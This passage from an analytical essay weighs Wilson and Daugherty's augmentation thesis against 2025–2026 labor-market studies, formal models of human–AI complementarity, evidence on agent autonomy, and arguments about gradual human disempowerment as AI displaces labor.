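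One of their results is the best evidence yet for Wilson and Daugherty's distinction between automation and augmentation. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Youth employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, but was flat or rising where they mostly work with Claude. Workers over 40 did slightly better in occupations where working with Claude was more common. The pattern for augmentation is less clear in newer data on how people use Claude. The classification also describes only current use, so it can't rule out Raisch and Krakowski's concern that today's augmentation will later become automation.

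Among the youngest workers, employment growth in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI was about 18 percentage points below that in the least exposed fifth. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they cannot yet settle whether AI caused this gap. Some of the differences between exposed and other jobs appeared before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Education matters most, because adjusting for the share of workers with a college degree shrinks the gap to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well leaves 8 points, which could be due to chance. A general slump in graduate jobs might therefore explain much of the gap. But education may also be part of how AI affects employment, since language models are especially good at the kind of written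 knowledge that colleges teach.

Two working papers from the US Census Bureau link exposure to AI with lower employment among young workers. *You're (not) Hired* compares industries within each state and finds that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent in the most exposed fifth of industries over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because companies hired less. The decline began immediately, before most companies could have reorganized work around the technology, so other causes probably contributed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) reports that among new graduates with the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13 percent. Earnings fell partly because graduates moved into lower-paying industries.

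A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and the nonprofit RAISE US finds that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if growth had continued at its pace from 2005 to 2019 (described in Irwin and Brown 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Here too, the shortfall comes mostly from people companies never hired.

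The 1.5 million figure is the difference from an earlier trend, and the report's researchers acknowledge that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for part of it. Entry-level jobs' share of postings is a more specific sign of AI's influence. It was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average in industries that use AI heavily, and almost unchanged elsewhere. The researchers warn that young people could miss the experience they need to advance. That would also be a problem for Wilson and Daugherty's companies, since the experts whom AI augments had to gain experience first.

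Other researchers see a smaller role for AI. McKinsey Quarterly reports that Yale's Budget Lab finds no clear effect of AI across the economy. It also reports that economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attribute much of the rise in unemployment among young graduates to remote work, which makes beginners harder to train. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested that explanation and found that adjusting for remote work alone reduced their 18-point difference only to about 15 points.

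A study from the investment firm Apollo suggests that AI can hurt workers' pay even when they keep their jobs. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They detected no effect on employment but found a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in occupations with high AI use, with the largest losses among low earners. They attribute this decline to AI, assuming that wages in these occupations would otherwise have moved in parallel with wages in the others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, find that employment has changed but base pay mostly has not. The employment results are easier to reconcile than the pay results, because an average for a whole occupation can hide a decline among its youngest workers.

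Together, these studies count against predictions of mass replacement. They give Wilson and Daugherty's forecast some support for experienced workers, and the least support for people looking for a first job in an occupation exposed to AI.

### Retraining

When Wilson and Daugherty's book appeared, Murray (2018) reported in Time that they thought government was not focused on retraining and business was doing too little. They also doubted that an education system built around four-year degrees would suit people who had to keep learning new skills. Critics who accuse them of ignoring displaced workers are therefore wrong. But this concession makes their forecast depend on retraining they already considered inadequate, and Brynjolfsson's argument about incentives suggests why companies might not provide it.

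Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consulting firm McKinsey, that about 11 million US workers in declining occupations may need to change jobs over the next decade, with a range of 6 million to 16 million. They think the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces, which is close to Wilson and Daugherty's view. But they also estimate that only about one in seven of those workers could move into a growing occupation with little or no retraining, and that roughly 85 percent of the growing jobs require some credential.

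Another limit of retraining by employers is that it can help a claims processor whose job is changing but not a graduate the insurer never hired. If AI mainly affects employment through hiring, as the payroll data suggest, much of the help would have to come from schools, governments or groups such as RAISE US. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026) lists two dozen large companies and philanthropies among that group's backers.

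### Davenport's defense

Davenport, whose book with Kirby was among the three that Raisch and Krakowski reviewed, defends the case for augmentation in *Decades of Fearing Automation but Hoping for Augmentation*, which looks back from 2026 on ten years of predictions. Two Oxford researchers had estimated in 2013 that 47 percent of US jobs were automatable, and the futurist Martin Ford had expected even burger flippers to lose their jobs. Neither outcome has occurred. Davenport concludes that AI has helped people with their work much more often than it has eliminated their jobs.

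Davenport is probably right, but his comparison favors his side. It sets every task that AI helps with against only those jobs that AI has eliminated completely, leaving out tasks that companies automated within surviving jobs and jobs they chose not to fill. He gives no figures for either side of the comparison, and he calls his own forecasts guesses. He admits he was wrong to advise people to specialize in work too rare to be worth automating, since automating such work turned out to be not very difficult or expensive.

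Davenport welcomes the *Canaries* study as the kind of careful observation the debate needs, but describes it as a finding about "a couple of jobs" and warns against generalizing from it. He notes that some entry-level workers, such as digital marketers, are doing well. The study's August 2026 version covers more than 600 occupations, and the gap it reports remains when the researchers exclude technology companies and computing jobs.

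## Whether the argument holds for AI that acts on its own

In 2018, when Daugherty and Wilson claimed that people and machines have complementary strengths, most AI systems gave answers that a person had to act on. AI agents can act on their own answers. If agents come to supply what people used to contribute, a person working with a machine will no longer outperform the machine alone, companies will have no reason to redesign work around such teams, and retraining will prepare workers for tasks that machines can do. Wilson and Daugherty's whole case therefore depends on people continuing to have strengths that machines lack.

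The human strengths in their book include creativity, social skill, dexterity and coping with scarce data, and Raisch and Krakowski also find intuition and common-sense reasoning there. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a recent review of the evidence, gives a somewhat different list. It concludes that people are better than AI at staying reliable over long tasks, solving truly new problems, knowing when they are wrong, learning from few examples and acting in the physical world.

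The two lists overlap most on dexterity and learning from little data. Robots succeed at only 12 percent of real household tasks, according to a 2026 index that the review cites. A child encounters fewer than 100 million words by age thirteen, while a language model trains on at least a thousand times as many. The newer list omits creativity and social skill, though the review concentrates on abilities that are easy to score. Margondai and colleagues also warn that the human lead has been shrinking from one benchmark to the next.

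### Limits that even critics assumed

In 2021, Raisch and Krakowski expected companies to keep needing people because of four limits on machines. Machines have no purposes of their own, so managers must set objectives and take responsibility for the results. Machines can offer options but can't weigh what no one has recorded, such as whether a candidate will fit in with a team. They lack human senses and emotions, so Symrise's system can't smell the perfumes it designs. Finally, "machines are limited to the specific task for which they have been trained," so managers must connect each automated task to the rest of the business.

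Language models have mostly overcome the last of these limits. In 2025, OpenAI tested models on 1,320 pieces of work from 44 occupations, and professionals judged the best model's output at least as good as a human expert's in just under half of them. That score is now dated, but a machine confined to one task could not have come close to it. Part of the limit remains, because models in use still don't learn continually from experience as an employee does.

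The limit on responsibility has held up better, because who should answer for a decision does not depend on who would make it best. The limit on unrecorded knowledge has weakened, because a model can now read emails and interview notes that describe a candidate informally.

Without these limits, Raisch and Krakowski's criticism becomes stronger. They thought that automating one task would create work for people in the tasks around it, as it did for Symrise's perfumers. If an agent can also do those surrounding tasks, automating the first one no longer creates that work.

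### When a pair beats both of its members

Researchers have begun to work out mathematically when a person still adds something to a capable machine. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a person who must estimate an unknown quantity with advice from an AI system. Suppose an insurance processor is estimating what a claim will finally cost. The model describes the situation with four numbers:

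- τ₀ is the precision of what anyone would know before looking at the claim. Precision is 1 divided by the variance of the errors, so a higher number means a better estimate.
- τ_H is the precision of what the processor learns from the claim.
- τ_A is the precision of what the AI learns from it.
- λ, the overlap, is the share of the AI's information that the processor already has. It runs from 0 to 1.

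The processor's weakness in this model is "correlation neglect," which means treating the AI's advice as independent evidence when it isn't. If she and the AI both rely on the same repair estimate, she takes their agreement as confirmation and counts the estimate twice. The expected squared errors are then:

- Person alone: 1 ÷ (τ₀ + τ_H)
- AI alone: 1 ÷ (τ₀ + τ_A)
- Pair: 1 ÷ *T* + 2λτ_A ÷ *T*², where *T* = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

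The last term is the cost of overlap. It disappears when λ is zero, because the processor is then right to treat the advice as independent. The pair beats both of its members only when the AI's precision lies between two thresholds:

(τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1) < τ_A < [τ_H − 2λτ₀ + √((τ_H − 2λτ₀)² + 8λτ_H(τ₀ + τ_H))] ÷ 4λ

Below the lower threshold, the AI adds too little to make up for the double counting, so the processor does better working alone. Above the upper threshold, the AI alone does better than the pair. If less than half of the AI's information overlaps with the processor's, the lower threshold is zero or less, so even a weak AI helps. More overlap raises the lower threshold and reduces the upper one, until they meet at λ = ½ + τ_H ÷ 2(τ₀ + τ_H). Beyond that point, the pair is never the best choice, however good the AI is.

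For example, if τ₀ and τ_H are both 1 and the overlap is two-thirds, the pair is best only when the AI's precision is between 0.67 and 1.11. Reducing the overlap to one-quarter raises that upper limit to 2.56.

| Overlap (λ) | AI's precision (τ_A) | Error, person alone | Error, AI alone | Error, pair | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | Person |
| 2/3 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | Pair |
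| 2/3 | 1.25 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.465 | AI |
| 1/4 | 1.25 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.367 | Pair |
| 1/4 | 3.00 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.260 | AI |

An AI with a precision of 1.25 should work alone in one case and with the processor in the other. The cases differ only in how much the AI and the processor know in common. This fits the experimental finding that pairs tend to fall short when the AI is the stronger member. It also makes Wilson and Daugherty's premise conditional. Amin and colleagues argue that overlap stays roughly constant in a field as long as AI draws on the same sources, while the AI's precision keeps rising. Unless people learn to use AI better, that precision eventually passes the upper threshold.

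However, the model also partly supports Wilson. Automation does better only because the processor double-counts evidence. If she combined the evidence perfectly, the pair's error in the third row would be 0.432, slightly better than the AI's 0.444. Training and better software could therefore keep pairs ahead for longer, which is close to what Wilson and Daugherty recommend. But that improvement is under 3 percent, and the model leaves out her salary. In the model, she also can't improve on the AI's accuracy, however well she reasons, unless she knows something it doesn't.

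Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reach a similar result with fewer assumptions about how people think. They ask how often the person and the AI correct each other's mistakes. Suppose an AI is right in 98 of 100 cases, and the person steps in only when she disagrees with it. She can correct at most two errors but could overturn as many as 98 right answers. To improve on the AI alone, she has to correct more errors than she introduces. In seven clinical case studies, they report a "dominance trap," in which people become less inclined to correct an AI that far outperforms them. They also find that pairs can still succeed when people trust the AI too readily, as long as the person and the AI make different mistakes.

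### How far agents work alone

These models describe single judgments, while an agent may make hundreds of decisions before anyone looks at its work. Much of the evidence on how much help agents need comes from OpenAI, which uses agents heavily and stands to benefit if they appear capable.

Agents are doing a much larger share of OpenAI researchers' daily work, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. It is less clear whether the extra machine hours are producing equally large gains in scientific output. Over six months, people also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

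Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. They also ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. That looks like augmentation, though eWeek points out that the researchers also had much more computing power, so the agents may not account for the whole increase. Meanwhile, several OpenAI teams have stopped holding office hours to help researchers with technical problems, because agents now do much of that work.

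Margondai and colleagues cite an older comparison, from a 2025 index, that also favors people on long tasks. The best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents at 32 hours. Agents have improved since then, so people may now need longer to pull ahead.

The evidence for 2026 supports Wilson and Daugherty's description of people and machines working together, even at a company that builds agents, but it gives much less support to the idea that this arrangement will last. Margondai and colleagues cite one measure by which the length of software task that AI systems can complete with 50 percent reliability has doubled about every seven months since 2019. A person who once did the work may end up only directing it. If directing the work takes less time than doing it, the same amount of work needs fewer people.

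### If institutions no longer need people's work

Some researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI think the loss of human work would do more than reduce employment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) does not mention Wilson or Daugherty, but its argument starts from a situation in which their premise, that humans and AI will keep complementary strengths, would be false.

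Kulveit and his co-authors observe that economies and governments serve people fairly well, but that nothing guarantees this. People keep these institutions serving them partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The institutions also depend on people's work, and the researchers think this dependence may matter more. About 60 percent of US economic output goes to pay for labor, and people spend those wages on what they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders.

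If machines did this work instead, both kinds of influence would weaken. A strike has little force when the employer doesn't need the strikers, and a government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which can neglect the public. They add that AI would pursue existing bad incentives more effectively, and that losses in one area would spread to others, as when companies use their wealth to influence laws. People might eventually be unable to command resources or affect decisions, even if no AI system rebelled.

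Competition drives much of the process. Wilson and Daugherty expect companies that keep people closely involved to win, while Kulveit and colleagues expect strict human oversight to become a serious disadvantage as AI improves. They also expect companies and workers to invest less in skills that machines may soon have, which would undermine retraining before the machines arrive. In a simplified scenario they adapt from economic research, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so a period of well-paid augmentation would not show that augmentation is permanent.

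The argument does more to explain what would follow if people stopped being useful than to show that they will. *Why do we need social singularity?*, an August 2026 critique of such scenarios, objects that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Norway is also an exception to the comparison with oil. Its oil wealth benefits the public, so a government that doesn't depend on its citizens' labor need not neglect them. The process won't get far if Wilson and Daugherty are right that human strengths will last, but if they are wrong, falling employment may be only part of the harm.

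Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, share many of these fears but see augmentation as part of the solution. They aren't responding to Wilson and Daugherty either. They predict "pyramid replacement," in which companies first stop hiring beginners and then use AI to replace each level of management in turn. They want to prolong the period in which people and AI do complementary work, so that people have time to gain skills, wealth and a share in the AI economy before their labor loses its value.

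Drago and Laine rely mainly on choosing which technology to build. They favor tools that people direct, rather than agents that do a whole job, and cheap, adaptable AI that lets small businesses profit from what they know. Government policy would support this through retraining for work that AI still does badly and a ban on AI systems owning assets or serving as executives. Drago and Laine admit that augmentation is not "an infinitely durable fix." They agree with Wilson that it is worth pursuing, but they think it will eventually be destroyed by competition, which Wilson and Daugherty rely on to spread it.

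### What Wilson and his co-authors answer

Wilson and Daugherty do not seem to have replied in print to Raisch and Krakowski, Kulveit's group, or Drago and Laine, but their work from 2024 onward contains several possible answers.

One argument for applying Wilson's claim to agents is that they create new work for people, such as training and directing AI systems. The reports on OpenAI in Fortune and eWeek suggest that such work exists, but neither shows how many people it will employ. Agents also need less direction as they become able to do more on their own.

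Another answer is that people will oversee the AI. Wilson and Daugherty recommend that workers learn "judgment integration," deciding what to do when a machine is uncertain. This works only if the machine signals its uncertainty, and in the studies that Margondai and colleagues cite, mostly of older models, language models expressed high confidence whether or not they were right. Overseers also have to keep their own skills, above all the ability to diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. Experience in aviation suggests that automation weakens this ability in pilots, though it leaves their manual skills largely intact.

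The warning from medicine is more disputed. After a group of clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies, the share of procedures in which experienced doctors working without it found precancerous growths fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent. The study covered only nineteen doctors, and differences between the patients before and after could explain the change. Wilson and Daugherty's argument from accountability still holds despite these problems, but one accountable doctor could sign off on the work of many agents.

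Wilson's advice to divide work by comparative advantage is his best answer to the possibility that AI becomes better than people at everything. Suppose an agent can review 10 contracts or settle 20 claims in an hour, while a person can review 1 contract or settle 4 claims. If the company has limited agent time, it should use the agent for contracts and the person for claims. Her four claims save 12 minutes of the agent's time, so if the agent costs $5 an hour, her hour is worth $1 to the company. Comparative advantage can therefore guarantee her useful work but not a wage she could live on. Drago and Laine quote the researcher Matthew Barnett's guess that human wages have about a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence before 2045.

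Wilson and his 2026 co-authors present Waymo as a leader, and it did rebuild a process around new technology, but its taxis have no driver to augment. The example supports Wilson's advice to redesign work but counts against his forecast, because the best redesign sometimes removes the person. His other answers are mainly about how to use people well while companies still need them. Only comparative advantage gives companies a reason to keep employing people once machines are better at every task, though perhaps for very low pay.
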